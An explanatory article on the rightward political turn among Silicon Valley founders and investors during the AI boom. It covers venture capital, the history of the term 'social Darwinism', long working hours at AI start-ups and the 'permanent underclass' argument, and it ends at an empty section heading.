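# The political shift in Silicon Valley's technology culture during the AI boom

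## Silicon Valley's people, money and politics before 2020

Silicon Valley is an informal name for the technology industry around the southern end of San Francisco Bay in California and, more loosely, for the whole American technology industry. From the 1990s, most of its leading figures sided with the Democratic Party. Since about 2020, a number of prominent founders and investors have turned against the party, adopted harsher language about competition and, in several well-known cases, backed Donald Trump. Critics describe this as a turn to right-wing values, or to social Darwinism, the view that competition separates the fit from the unfit and that nobody should interfere. Others think that founders' opinions hardly changed, or that company leaders seek favor with whoever holds power. Some of these founders and investors now build or finance advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and they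 lobby over the rules that will govern it.

### Four groups under one name

In political argument, "Silicon Valley" can mean any of four groups. Founders start companies and usually keep a large ownership stake. Venture investors, or venture capitalists, buy stakes in young companies, mostly with other people's money. Executives run the large established firms, such as Google and Meta (which owns Facebook). Employees, many of them engineers, far outnumber the other three groups. The phrase "tech elite" covers founders, chief executives and venture investors, but not employees.

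Some people belong to more than one group. Mark Zuckerberg founded Meta and still runs it. Marc Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape before he co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture firms. But the groups have different interests. The head of a large company has to deal with every administration because the firm will need permits, contracts and approval for mergers. A venture investor cares about whether start-ups can be sold and how the government taxes the gains. An engineer on a work visa may care most about immigration law.

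Niels Selling, a political scientist who studied the American tech industry with Pontus Strimling, described the results in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Unique values among workers in tech*. Tech workers were more liberal than workers in every other sector except arts and entertainment, and no sector's workforce was more hostile to established authority. Tech leaders were less conservative than leaders in other industries, but the gap between them and their employees was still the fourth largest of the eighteen sectors because the employees were so far to the left.

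Averages can also hide a split within a group, because moves in opposite directions can cancel out. Semafor's *Elon Musk’s employees don’t share his politics* cites a report by the Columbia law professor Reilly Steel, who found that corporate employees had moved left over two decades while Silicon Valley executives, once fairly united in their donations, were splitting into left-wing and right-wing factions.

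Each common measure also captures a different population. Election returns cover all voters, including nurses and pensioners, while donation records cover only people who give. Endorsements come from a few people with a public audience. Two findings about 2024 that seem to conflict can therefore both be correct. Voters in Santa Clara County, which contains most of the Valley, preferred Kamala Harris to Trump by 68% to 28%, according to *Even as tech bosses swing to the right* (Riccardi, 2025). In the same year, about a dozen high-ranking tech figures besides Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, declared for Trump, by a count in The New York Review of Books, and almost all of Trump's supporters in the Valley's elite worked in venture capital.

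### How venture capital works

Venture capital firms invest in young companies in exchange for part ownership, expecting a few large successes to make up for many failures. A firm raises a fund from outside backers, called limited partners, such as pension funds, university endowments and rich families. The firm's own partners choose the companies. The firm gets money back only at an "exit", when a larger company buys the start-up or the start-up sells shares to the public, which can take ten years. The partners usually keep about a fifth of the profit, plus a yearly fee.

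Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of twenty companies, $100 million in all, and ignore the fees.

| What happens | Companies | Each returns | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company fails | 10 | nothing | nothing |
| The fund gets its stake back | 5 | $5 million | $25 million |
| The stake triples | 4 | $15 million | $60 million |
| The stake grows thirtyfold | 1 | $150 million | $150 million |
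| Whole fund | 20 | | $235 million |

One of the twenty companies produces 64% of the money the fund returns. If it had failed too, the fund would have returned $85 million and lost $15 million. A more careful partner who recovered the stake in five of the ten failures but missed the winner would end up with $110 million, a poor result after ten years. Avoiding failures matters much less than investing in the one company that grows enormously.

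Real funds show the same pattern. Dixon (2015), in *Performance Data and the ‘Babe Ruth’ Effect in Venture Capital*, used records from Horsley Bridge, which has invested in hundreds of venture funds since 1985. About 6% of the investments produced about 60% of the returns. The best funds lost money on investments more often than the good ones did, but their big winners returned almost 70 times the money invested, compared with about 20 times at the good funds. The records cover only funds that one investor chose to back, and Dixon works at Andreessen Horowitz, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole industry.

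This arithmetic helps explain why a few investors are so outspoken. One early stake in the right company can make a partner rich and famous, and the fame helps in the next round. Founders of promising companies can choose their investors, and limited partners have to decide whom to trust years before any results come in. An investor who can tell a persuasive story about the future, on a podcast or a social network, has an advantage with both groups. Investors are probably also freer to speak than the head of a big consumer company, who has to keep customers and tens of thousands of staff.

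Venture capitalists have reasons to speak about politics. As The New York Review of Books recounts, American venture capital grew rapidly only after a lobbying campaign. In 1978, after pressure from an electronics trade group, Congress cut the tax rate on capital gains by almost half. A year later the Department of Labor loosened a rule that had kept pension funds away from such risky investments. Venture firms managed about $2.5 billion in 1977 and $12 billion in 1983. Antitrust policy also affects venture capitalists directly, since a regulator who stops Google from buying start-ups removes one of the ways they can cash out their investments.

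The AI boom has concentrated the money further. PitchBook (2026) reports that five venture firms raised 73.1% of all new venture commitments in the first quarter of 2026, and that five companies received $195.6 billion. AI companies took $355.9 billion of the $412.7 billion in venture capital invested in American companies in the first half of the year, according to SiliconANGLE's *US venture funding hits $412.7B in first half as AI deals dominate* (2026).

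### "The Californian Ideology"

Complaints that the Valley is drifting right are at least thirty years old. The classic statement is *The Californian Ideology*, an essay by Barbrook and Cameron, two members of a research centre at the University of Westminster in London. Some writers date the essay to 1995 and others to 1996. Hepp, Schmitz and Schneider (2023) established in *Afterlives of the Californian Ideology* that the London magazine *Mute* published the first version on 1 September 1995 and the journal *Science as Culture* published an extended version in 1996.

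Barbrook and Cameron claimed that two opposed traditions had merged on the West Coast. The counterculture of the 1960s wanted free expression and communal life, and some of its members believed that electronic media would bring these about by creating an "electronic agora" where anyone could speak without fear of censorship. The free-market right of the 1980s and 1990s expected the same technology to create an "electronic marketplace" of entrepreneurs, free from government interference. These visions conflict, but Barbrook and Cameron thought people could hold both because both traditions disliked the state and believed that technology would settle the matter by itself.

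They also explained who found this attractive. Skilled workers in computing and media, whom they called the "virtual class", were well paid and had much control over their own day, but worked on contracts with no promise of another. The new creed suited these workers because they resented authority and could not challenge the market.

Much of the essay argues that the free-market half rests on bad history. American taxpayers paid for nearly all of the Internet's first twenty years. IBM built its first programmable digital computer only after the Defense Department asked for one. When Japanese firms threatened to take over the microchip market, libertarian businessmen in California joined a state-sponsored cartel with no apparent qualms. Barbrook and Cameron thought the right-wing version was already winning in 1995, after Republicans won Congress the year before. They cited an editor of *Wired*,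 the new industry's magazine, who held that the market's invisible hand and Darwinian evolution were the same thing.

Louis Rossetto, *Wired*'s founder, dismissed the essay's argument as a Marxist reflex and replied that rich early buyers make new technology cheap for everyone else. Jeffrey Kaplan, a veteran of the Bay Area counterculture, made the more damaging objection that faith in technology had never been typical of the counterculture. If he was right, there was little basis for the fusion the essay described. The essay's evidence was certainly thin. Barbrook told Schneider (2023), in *Polemic Becomes Canon*, that he and his co-author had been too busy setting up a master's course to do research in the Bay Area, and had relied on books, magazines and the Internet.

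Later scholars filled this gap. Hepp and colleagues point to the historian Fred Turner, who in 2006 traced links among the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a countercultural guide to tools, an early computer hobbyists' club, the online community The WELL and *Wired*. Turner's history supports the claim that the fusion occurred in one influential network, but it does not show what most people who started companies believed. The essay describes founders less accurately. In a 2017 survey, most founders rejected libertarianism and agreed with Democrats on nearly everything except regulation, as one of the survey's organisers recalled in *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* (Malhotra, 2023).

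### The alliance with the Democrats

The Valley had not always been Democratic. Its early chip makers depended almost entirely on Pentagon money, and the men who got rich in that business, such as David Packard of Hewlett-Packard, were often Republicans. Santa Clara County chose the Republican in every presidential election from 1972 to 1984. Michael Dukakis narrowly won it for the Democrats in 1988 with a business-friendly programme, which Bill Clinton then developed. The New York Review of Books attributes the change to flattery as much as to policy, since Democratic politicians promised to govern for tech's benefit and said everyone would gain.

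Under Barack Obama, president from 2009 to 2017, Silicon Valley and the Democratic Party grew very close. Staff moved back and forth between the administration and tech companies, and San Francisco joined New York and Los Angeles as a main stop for Democratic fundraisers. In Malhotra's account, tech leaders supported the party on social questions, redistribution and trade while working inside it to pull regulatory policy to the right, and in exchange the administration regulated them lightly. Democrats felt comfortable accepting the industry's money because they thought of software as clean, unlike oil or manufacturing.

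Labour was the weak point in Silicon Valley's alliance with the Democratic Party. Founders disliked unions, which were an older ally of the party. Brookings' *Are technology workers disrupting the Democratic Party?* makes the strong claim that Democratic leaders had sided with innovation on every issue where labour and tech clashed. That support depended on the leaders' goodwill, and the companies had little influence over the party's voters or activists.

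Trump's 2016 victory initially seemed to strengthen the bond. The investor Peter Thiel backed Trump, but he was an exception among the Valley's leaders. Riccardi reports that when Google employees walked out in early 2017 over Trump's immigration restrictions, the company's co-founder and its chief executive joined them.

### The backlash after 2016

The same election changed how Democrats saw the industry. Misinformation and foreign interference on social networks suggested that software companies could harm the public without polluting. By the autumn of 2017, Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley's long-term politics*, by a member of the founders' survey team, described an "extraordinary backlash", with calls to regulate Facebook as a utility, treat Google as a monopoly and unionise Uber's drivers. Quartz's *Silicon Valley is a political force, or five of them* reported that speakers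 at a state Democratic convention in San Diego attacked Musk as a union-buster while tech lobbyists handed out pamphlets against bills such as California's new privacy law.

Employees turned against their leaders in the same years. Some campaigned against their companies' contracts with the Pentagon and other government agencies. The New Republic's *The Stark Political Divide Between Tech CEOs and Their Employees* argues that the campaigners were organising as workers, which was new, and breaking with the mixture of anti-statism and hippie liberalism still common among their bosses. It rejects the idea, raised by newspaper commentators, that the campaigns reflected the Valley's old libertarianism. In 2018 Google staff walked out over a large exit package for an executive. Alan Craige, who has worked in the industry in Ireland and the United States, recalls in the Dublin Review of Books' *Uncanny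 Valley* (2025) that Google's leaders supported the protest in public and fought it in private, and that two of its organisers were gone by the following year. He thinks staff could press their employers because skilled people were scarce and could easily change jobs, and that they lost that power in the layoffs after the pandemic.

Malhotra uses the economist Albert Hirschman's terms to describe the choice tech leaders then faced. Unhappy members of a coalition can argue from within, which Hirschman called "voice", or leave, which he called "exit". During the 2020 primaries, the Valley's magnates were still using voice, mainly to oppose the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders.

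### Chronology, 2020 to 2026

The New York Review of Books covers many of the events up to mid-2024, and Riccardi covers the first months of Trump's second term. *Big Tech's Left Turn* (Passantino, 2026) covers the weeks around the 2026 midterm elections.

- 2020: Some tech leaders object to Covid lockdowns and, after the murder of George Floyd, to new racial-equity efforts.
- August 2021: President Joe Biden's White House leaves Musk out of a meeting of electric-vehicle makers.
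- October 2022: Musk buys Twitter, later renaming it X.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and the AI boom begins.
- 2023: Venture fundraising drops 60% after two record years.
- October 2023: Biden orders developers of large AI models to share safety-test results with the government.
- June 2024: The investor David Sacks hosts a San Francisco fundraiser that brings Trump $12 million.
- July 2024: Musk, Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorse Trump, who picks the former venture investor J.D. Vance as running mate.
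- November 2024: Trump wins the presidency.
- January 2025: Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai attend the inauguration; Trump revokes Biden's AI order.
- April 2025: Thousands march against Trump and Musk in San Jose, with no tech executives in sight.
- June 2025: Musk, newly out of government, quarrels publicly with Trump.
- July 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws.
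- December 2025: Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
- September 2026: Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Sam Altman and others sign on to Trump's "Super Intelligence" agenda at the White House, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Says Tech Leaders Misread Politics by Backing Trump* (2026).
- Late October 2026: Meta parts with Joel Kaplan, its main link to Trump's circle.
- 3 November 2026: Republicans lose both houses of Congress.
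- 11 November 2026: *Politico* publishes an interview in which Alex Karp, head of the data company Palantir, uses the word "progressive" eight times to describe himself.
- 13 November 2026: Two Democratic senators tell Musk to preserve records on satellite service in Ukraine.

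## What counts as a survival-of-the-fittest value

The journalist Jonathan Weber (2026), in the May *Fortune* article *‘Change the World’ idealism is dying in Silicon Valley*, accused the right-wing tech executives who gained power in Trump's second term of giving up "inclusive humanist values" for militaristic nationalism and "a harshly Darwinian view of capitalist competition". Weber edited a newsmagazine about the internet industry during the dot-com boom. He did not define "Darwinian", which can mean anything from a taste for hard work to a belief that society should let the poor starve.

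A usable test needs something narrower. Social Darwinism combines three claims about competition among people or groups:

- The merit claim: competition sorts people by ability and effort, so those who win are mostly those who deserve to.
- The progress claim: this sorting makes society as a whole better.
- The no-help claim: helping the losers does harm, because it interferes with the sorting.

A social Darwinist holds all three claims. The claim that losers should not be helped matters most in politics, because it turns an opinion about who wins into a reason to deny people welfare.

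### From Spencer to Hofstadter

Herbert Spencer, an English philosopher, published much of this in *Social Statics* in 1851, eight years before Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. He granted that it seems hard when sickness ruins a labourer, or when widows and orphans must struggle to stay alive, but wrote that these "harsh fatalities" are "full of the highest beneficence" when considered alongside the interests of all humanity. Spencer coined "survival of the fittest" in his *Principles of Biology* in 1864, as another name for what Darwin called natural selection. *Origins of the myth of social Darwinism* (Leonard, 2009) recounts that Darwin adopted the phrase only in 1869, after his fellow naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace persuaded him.

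Spencer and Darwin disagreed about how improvement happens. Darwin's theory starts from chance differences between individuals. Spencer thought that people who exert themselves improve their minds and bodies and pass the improvement on to their children, an idea known as Lamarckism, which biologists have since abandoned. He therefore believed that competition helps both by removing the weak and by making everyone else try harder, and that public relief undermines both effects. In the extracts collected in New Learning Online's *Herbert Spencer on the Survival of the Fittest*, he complains that welfare laws let the worst fitted multiply. He also complains that these laws sap effort ("Take away the demand for exertion, and you will ensure inactivity"), an objection that doesn't depend on biology.

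In his most notorious line, Spencer wrote of people too weak to survive that "it is best they should die". Liberty Matters' *Spencer on Poverty* (2014) points out that he immediately went on to approve of people softening the process out of sympathy for one another. Elsewhere in the same book, he accepted private charity that helps people to help themselves, even for spendthrifts, once hardship had taught them a lesson. He condemned compulsory relief outright. He therefore applied the claim that the weak should not be helped firmly to the state but only loosely to private givers. The essay still describes him as cold, and notes that he later wrote as if most of the poor had themselves to blame.

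William Graham Sumner, who taught at Yale, made all three claims in his essay *The Challenge of Facts*. He argued that nature rewards the fittest, so that under liberty people receive "just in proportion to their works". He allowed only two options: "liberty, inequality, survival of the fittest", which he said carries society forward, and "not-liberty, equality, survival of the unfittest", which he said drags it down. He thought poor laws tend to produce a large and miserable population. But he also admitted that the son of prudent ancestors has immense advantages over the son of vicious ones, as does the man with capital over the man with none. This weakens his claim about merit, because part of the winner's reward then comes from having had the right parents.

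Neither man called himself a social Darwinist. The historian Richard Hofstadter attached the label to them in 1944 in *Social Darwinism in American Thought*. He argued that late nineteenth-century America saw itself in the "tooth-and-claw version of natural selection", and that its dominant groups could therefore present competition "as a thing good in itself". He did not blame Darwin's theory, which he called a neutral instrument that could serve opposite ideologies.

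Leonard uses figures from JSTOR, a database of academic journals, to show how much the book popularized the term. The term appeared eleven times before 1916, in 49 articles and reviews from 1916 to 1943, and 4,258 times from 1944 to May 2007. JSTOR holds many more articles from the later years, but even as a share of everything searched, the term was more than seven times as common after 1944 as in the preceding period.

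### A name that almost nobody accepted

The historian Robert Bannister wrote in the preface to *Social Darwinism* (1988) that a social Darwinist was "something nobody wanted to be". He found that the free-market writers of the late nineteenth century seldom appealed to Darwin and were often frightened of his theory, while socialists and reformers appealed to it far more. He thought the conservative school of social Darwinists was invented by its opponents. Leonard agrees. Businessmen who opposed reform were much more likely to cite religion, the common good or stories of poor boys who made their fortunes.

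In *Social Darwinism Revisited*, Hodgson (2024) searched a larger, multilingual version of JSTOR and found only 126 articles or reviews that used the term "social Darwinism" up to 1939, almost always as a criticism. He found nobody who applied it to Spencer or Sumner before 1933. Earlier critics mostly applied it to people who glorified war and struggle between races or nations, and both Spencer and Sumner opposed militarism.

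The slogans, at least, were common. Bannister (2006), in an essay also called *Social Darwinism*, reported that searchable archives contain thousands of social uses of phrases like "survival of the fittest" from 1870 to 1900. Most of these uses were decorative. Writers applied the phrases to opera sets and yoga, and by the turn of the century advertisers were using them to sell whiskey and watches.

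Some scholars think these historians read too literally. *Social Darwinism* (O'Connell and Ruse, 2021) treats its subject as a real tradition that began with Darwin and Spencer and spread to American thought, and others argue that people can absorb a doctrine without ever naming its source. Hodgson replies that such historians first decide which traits count as social Darwinism and then find people who have them. His objection also limits the three-claim test, which can establish whether somebody holds a view but not whether they got it from Spencer. A critic who used a different list of traits would also identify different people.

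By the 1980s "social Darwinism" was a common insult. Walter Mondale, the Democrat who ran against Ronald Reagan in 1984, said he believed "in social decency, not social Darwinism". In one of Bannister's examples, *The New York Times* called out-of-control cyclists in Central Park "social Darwinism on wheels".

### Merit, markets and natural selection

A person can accept the merit claim and reject the other two. Most players in a chess tournament would agree that the final table ranks them roughly by skill. Few think that the ranking improves humanity, and it would be odd to think that lending money to the last-placed player does harm. Andrew Carnegie, the steel magnate, accepted more of the doctrine. He wrote that industrial development had brought about "the survival of the fittest" along with an alarming split between rich and poor. But as Bannister notes in a 2006 essay, Carnegie's remedy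 was higher inheritance taxes and large-scale philanthropy, which is hard to reconcile with the no-help claim.

Meritocracy is the principle that positions should go to the people best able to fill them. Someone who believes in it may want the state to pay for schools and doctors so that poor children can compete. The belief is also older and broader than any ideas borrowed from biology. Leonard quotes another historian who judged that a great many Americans in the late nineteenth century believed success was merited and failure deserved, and that their belief did not rest on Darwin.

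The usual case for market competition does not need the merit claim. Bannister points out that an economist who favours competition because it guarantees low prices is not a social Darwinist. Competition between two bakeries makes bread cheaper even if the baker who goes bankrupt was just unlucky and the state then supports the baker's family.

In natural selection, inherited traits that help an organism leave more descendants become more common. By this measure, a poor mother of six is more successful than a childless billionaire. Bannister found a few nineteenth-century articles that applied the theory to society this literally. These articles expressed concern that medicine and sanitation allowed the unfit to have children, and they typically called for more government control, whereas Spencer and Sumner wanted less.

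### Why "this wins" does not imply "this is good"

In biology, "fittest" means best suited to particular conditions, so which organisms are fittest can change when conditions do. Sumner himself conceded that "rattlesnakes may survive where horses perish". The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley complained that "fittest" "has a connotation of 'best'", and that "best" has a moral flavour. In an 1890 letter reproduced in *Huxley bites Spencer* (Carr, 2020), he wrote that replacing "natural selection" with Spencer's phrase had done much harm for this reason.

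The same is true of companies. Suppose one messaging app beats its rival because it is more reliable, while in another country an app wins because its owner has enough investors' money to give it away until the rival goes bankrupt. Both winners were the fitter competitor in their own market, but only the first result gives any reason to think that the better app won. To conclude that a winner is good, a person must also believe that the contest rewards something worth having, and winning doesn't show that it does.

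The philosopher G. E. Moore accused Spencer in 1903 of equating survival with goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Spencer* rejects the accusation. Spencer was a utilitarian, who judged conduct by the happiness it produces, and he believed that societies which respect equal freedom are both happier and likelier to last. So he did have the further premise, although it is a claim about how societies develop and may be false. Defenders of today's technology markets can supply a similar premise by claiming that these markets produce cheaper goods or better medicine, which other people can check. Hofstadter ended his book by asking for judgments of this kind, based on the social consequences of competition rather than its supposed biological ones.

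### Four test cases

A venture investor who expects most companies in a fund to fail is making a forecast, and a sensible one given the arithmetic of venture capital. The investor may think luck decides which company grows thirtyfold, and so reject the merit claim. Refusing more money to a failing start-up isn't the no-help claim either, because a company is not a person. Its engineers can find other jobs and its founder can try again. The investor would become a social Darwinist by adding that those engineers should get no unemployment pay in the meantime, because supporting the losers makes society weaker.

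A firm that dismisses its lowest-ranked tenth every year comes closer. Its managers presumably believe that the ranking tracks merit and that removing the bottom improves the firm. But because the ranking is relative, a team of ten excellent engineers still loses one, even if a competitor would gladly hire that person. The managers also don't need an opinion about whether society benefits. Severance terms are a better guide than the ranking to whether the firm is acting on the no-help claim. A firm that pays a year's salary and helps people find work is not, but a firm that pays nothing may just be ungenerous.

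The advertisements of Artisan, a San Francisco start-up that sells AI software for sales work, are a harder case. IBTimes UK's *'Stop Hiring Humans' Billboards Spread Across US Cities* reports that the company launched its "Stop hiring humans" campaign in October 2024 and later took it to Times Square and to bus stops across Manhattan. Other posters promised that "Artisans", the company's name for its software workers, would not complain about work-life balance. Another line, according to The Independent, was "Artisans are excited to work 70+ hours a week". The newspaper also reports that the company received hundreds of death threats and hate mail. The chief executive, Jaspar Carmichael-Jack, conceded that the advertisements were "somewhat dystopian, but so is AI", as quoted by BusinessCloud, and said that boring messages do not attract attention.

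One hostile blog post, Certain Sound's *Silicon Valley Hates You*, uses the campaign to argue that generative AI is rooted in contempt for humanity. It quotes a 2024 statement from Artisan that the people who were angry "aren't our target audience". The posters were callous, but they compared workers with software, not strong people with weak ones, to give employers a reason to buy a product. The slogans did not claim that society improves when displaced sales staff go without help.

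Carmichael-Jack has since argued the opposite. In *Why we put "stop hiring humans" on billboards* (2026), he wrote that the slogan referred to a category of tedious work, such as sending mass emails to strangers, and called for a "real universal income" well above survival level and a three- or four-day working week when society is ready for it. Artisan retired the slogan in August 2026 and set out to hire its first human for the sales job that its software partly automates. The essay is marketing and came long after the backlash, so it is weak evidence of what he thought in 2024. But it is better evidence on the no-help claim than the posters are, because it discusses what the losers should get.

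A founder who works ninety hours a week and votes for generous welfare is clearly not a social Darwinist. Long hours may come from ambition, fear or enjoyment, and even a 996 schedule (9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week) doesn't show what a person thinks the unemployed should receive. This founder may believe that hard work explains success, which is the merit claim, but the vote rules out the no-help claim. People who dread the "permanent underclass", those who would be left without economic power once AI can replace their labour, are not necessarily social Darwinists either, because they can expect a harsh sorting without approving of it.

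### What Weber's evidence supports

Weber's best evidence is Marc Andreessen's 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". In Weber's summary, Andreessen thinks that free-market "techno-capitalism" will solve every problem if people work hard and banish enemy ideas such as "tech ethics" and "trust and safety". This is the progress claim in a strong form. But the hostility to tech ethics is hostility to restraints on companies, and a person can oppose those restraints while favouring help for people who lose their jobs. Carmichael-Jack, for example, does not want to slow the technology down but does want income support for those people. The online movement effective accelerationism does argue partly from evolution, but Weber does not cite it.

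Weber also reports that tech firms quickly dropped their commitments to diversity and the defence of immigrants after the 2024 election. This is at most weak evidence for the merit claim. An executive who thinks that open competition already picks the best people would have a reason to end diversity programmes, but Weber describes the firms as quietly acquiescing to Trump on other matters, so they may have dropped these commitments because of political pressure rather than their leaders' beliefs.

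As evidence of militarism, Weber points to heavy investment in military technology and to Trae Stephens, a co-founder of the weapons company Anduril, who has called for "patriotic" investment so that America can build fast enough to beat China. The competitors here are nations, so Weber's charge is close to what critics meant by social Darwinism before the 1930s. But people can want their own country to win without believing that whichever country wins deserves to.

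Weber's other points are about money. He finds the entrepreneurs he meets "younger and more money-obsessed than ever", but this is a personal impression, and people can be greedy without holding any view about who deserves what. He adds that Andreessen's venture firm had spent more than $115 million on the midterm elections by May 2026, seeking an advantage for its cryptocurrency and AI investments. If he is right about the motive, the firm was not leaving the outcome to competition. Sumner would have objected, since Leonard recounts that in 1909 he attacked the Republican Party for using power to serve the rich.

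Weber's evidence therefore supports the progress claim, mainly for Andreessen and people who agree with his manifesto. It gives the merit claim a little support and the no-help claim none. Weber quotes no executive who argues that unemployment pay, public health care or charity makes society worse, so "harshly Darwinian" describes the executives' tone more than their doctrine.

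## Long hours and the fear of being left behind in AI startups

Since 2022, executives at American technology companies have spoken more harshly to their workers, announcing mass layoffs and demanding longer hours. Some AI start-ups now state the expected hours in their job advertisements. These statements are well documented, but much less is known about how many hours people actually work or whether those hours have anything to do with politics.

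### Layoffs, "hardcore" work and founder mode

In November 2022, a few weeks after buying Twitter and days after laying off about half its staff, Elon Musk emailed the remaining employees that they would need to be "extremely hardcore". He wrote that this meant working long hours at high intensity, and that only exceptional performance would count as a passing grade. Employees had until the next afternoon to agree or leave with three months' severance pay, and hundreds left.

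Other companies cut jobs with less drama. Meta dismissed 11,000 people that same month and announced 10,000 further cuts in March 2023, during what Mark Zuckerberg called its "year of efficiency". He said he had hired on the assumption that the pandemic's surge in online business would last, and it didn't. Google cut 12,000 jobs in January 2023. The Guardian's *12-Hour Days, No Weekends* (2026) cites an estimate that tech companies laid off about 250,000 workers worldwide in 2025. Many of the companies blamed AI, though the newspaper cautions that the full reasons are often more complicated.

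Layoffs made it easier for companies to push workers harder. Mike Robbins, an executive coach who has worked with Google and Microsoft, told The Guardian that companies can be "a little more demanding" once they are less scared of losing people. During the pandemic, companies wanted him to talk about burnout and belonging. "Quite frankly, we've stopped talking about all that," he said. Robbins is only one consultant, but others in the industry also describe workers losing bargaining power.

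*Founder Mode* (Graham, 2024), an essay critics often mention alongside Musk's email, addresses a different subject, how founders run their companies. Paul Graham co-founded Y Combinator, which funds and coaches start-ups. He drew on a talk by Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, who had followed the usual advice to hire good people and leave them alone, with disastrous results. In what Graham calls "manager mode", a chief executive deals only with the people directly below and doesn't ask how they run their departments. In "founder mode", the chief executive also deals directly with people further down. Steve Jobs, for example, held a yearly retreat for the 100 people he considered most important at Apple, whatever their rank.

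In the essay, Graham expresses a strong distrust of professional managers and writes that senior executives include "some of the most skillful liars in the world", but he doesn't mention working hours or layoffs. His evidence is the testimony of successful founders at a Y Combinator event, which leaves out founders who ignored their managers and ruined their companies. He predicted that founders who can't delegate would misuse the idea as an excuse. The idea spread very quickly, and *Why Paul Graham's 'founder mode' became a rallying cry* (Garfinkle, 2024) describes nonstop discussion in the industry over the Labor Day weekend.

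### 996 comes to America

The 996 schedule, a 72-hour week, comes from Chinese technology companies, though China has since outlawed it. Fortune (2025), summarising a *Wired* report, described Bay Area start-ups adopting similar hours, with AI companies especially open about it. Rilla, an AI start-up in New York, told applicants not to apply unless they were excited about working about 70 hours a week in person. A year later, the company was spending $1.7 million a year on housing stipends so that staff could live near the office and work 72-hour weeks (Stan, 2026).

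The Week's *The 996 economy* reports that Sonatic, an AI start-up in San Francisco, advertised a job that required attendance seven days a week and offered free housing, free food delivery and a subscription to a dating service. In October 2026, Hindustan Times' *The Silicon Valley job that demands three years of 24/7 hustle* described bosses "in tech and beyond" as "radically candid" about the hours they want.

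Olson and Bobrowsky (2025), in *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race*, reported that top researchers and executives at the biggest AI labs also regularly worked 80 to 100 hours a week, and that several compared their situation to war. Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic have described working more than 90 hours a week during development pushes that last for weeks, according to TechSpot's *AI is making their jobs harder, not easier* (2026).

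These figures all come from workers' own accounts, and reporters look for striking cases. The Guardian found one founder who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and an employee whose bosses live in a two-bedroom apartment and work there, sometimes until 3 a.m. Such accounts show that extreme schedules exist, but not how common they are.

### Advertisements and Saturday meals

For *The 996 Question*, the jobs board Fast AI Startup Jobs used a language model to search 28,406 open positions at AI start-ups for explicit mentions of long hours, weekend work or an unusually intense pace. Using data from 4 August 2026, it found such language in 1,338 postings, or 4.7%. These came from 218 companies, about one in six of those hiring.

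Fourteen companies produced 745 of the 1,338 postings, and without them the share falls to 2.2%. Some of these companies probably use one template for every job, since 94% of the postings at the nuclear start-up Radiant contain the language. The share was 58% at FluidStack and 7% at Crusoe, although both are AI infrastructure companies of similar size.

The count treats "expect an intense pace" the same as a demand for 996, which makes the schedule look more common than it is. But it also misses every company that works its staff hard without advertising it. According to the jobs board, the count measures what companies write, and no public dataset records the hours people work at these companies.

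The other measurement comes from Ramp, which issues corporate payment cards. Ramp's *Our data shows San Francisco tech workers are working Saturdays* (2025) looked at when employees of San Francisco businesses paid for restaurant meals, delivery and takeout. It compared each hour's share of the week's transactions in January to August 2025 with the same months of 2024. The share for the hours from about noon to midnight on Saturday was higher in 2025, a rise Ramp had not seen in earlier years. In New York the increase was about a quarter as large and came mostly after 8 p.m., which looks more like late dinners than an extra working day.

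Ramp's data can't establish its conclusion that "996 is real". A Saturday lunch on the company card doesn't show that anyone started at nine or stayed until nine. Saturday's share of meals can also rise without anyone working an extra hour. If a firm's staff charge 100 meals a week, eight of them on Saturday, and then charge twelve fewer on the other days, Saturday's share rises from 8% to about 9%.

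Restaurant habits were also changing before 996 arrived. Axios' *Weekend restaurant traffic is on the rise in San Francisco* (2024) reports, using data from the payments company Square, that the weekend's share of restaurant transactions in the city grew from 28% in 2019 to 34% in 2023. The national share rose almost as much, from about 30% to 35%. But those figures cover all diners, and a slow national trend would not explain a sudden increase on company cards in one city. The Ramp data are therefore decent evidence that more people in San Francisco worked on Saturdays in 2025, but weak evidence that they worked 72-hour weeks.

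### The permanent underclass argument

Some of the people working these hours believe they have little time left to get rich. The word "underclass" caught on in the United States in the 1960s, for factory workers whom automation had left behind. The new version, the "permanent underclass", is partly a joke. Kyle Chayka, writing in *The New Yorker*, quotes a satirical account on X that gave its readers two years "to create a podcast in order to escape the permanent underclass". The argument behind the joke has four steps:

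1. AI and robots become able to do nearly all work more cheaply than people can.
2. Wages lose their value, because no employer will pay a person much more than the machine costs.
3. Income then comes from owning things, such as shares, land or computing power. People without property can't save enough from wages to buy it, so everyone stays in the class they are in.
4. Anyone who wants to be an owner must therefore become one before the machines are ready.

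An engineer who earns $150,000 a year might save $30,000 of it. If software can do the same job for $20,000, the engineer's pay will fall towards $20,000 and the saving will stop. A neighbour who owns $5 million in shares that pay 4% a year will still receive $200,000, and probably more if AI raises profits, so the engineer can't catch up by working harder.

The deadline comes from forecasts of fast AI progress. Moneywise traces much of the anxiety to an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who called it "strikingly plausible" that AI models could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. In his forecast, AI would then improve itself.

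Economists disagree about the first step. *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (Sun, 2026), an essay first published in *The New York Times*, cites Anton Korinek, who suggests that no human job is safe in the long run once AI outperforms people at everything. David Autor expects new industries to appear that we can't foresee, just as people once couldn't foresee the job of flight attendant. If Autor is right, people will still be paid for some work, and the second step fails too.

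The third step assumes that governments will leave property and taxes as they are. In 2021, Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted the same shift of power from labour to capital, but proposed heavy taxes on land and on AI companies' shares in response. When Sun asked Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, whether AI would create a permanent underclass, he answered that "this is basically a societal choice".

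The last step is weaker than it seems, even for someone who accepts the others. Most start-ups make nobody rich, and a person who only wanted to own capital before a deadline could buy shares in a large listed company and work normal hours. Working 72 hours a week for a stake in a start-up makes more sense for someone who has no savings to invest or would enjoy the work anyway.

### Who believes it

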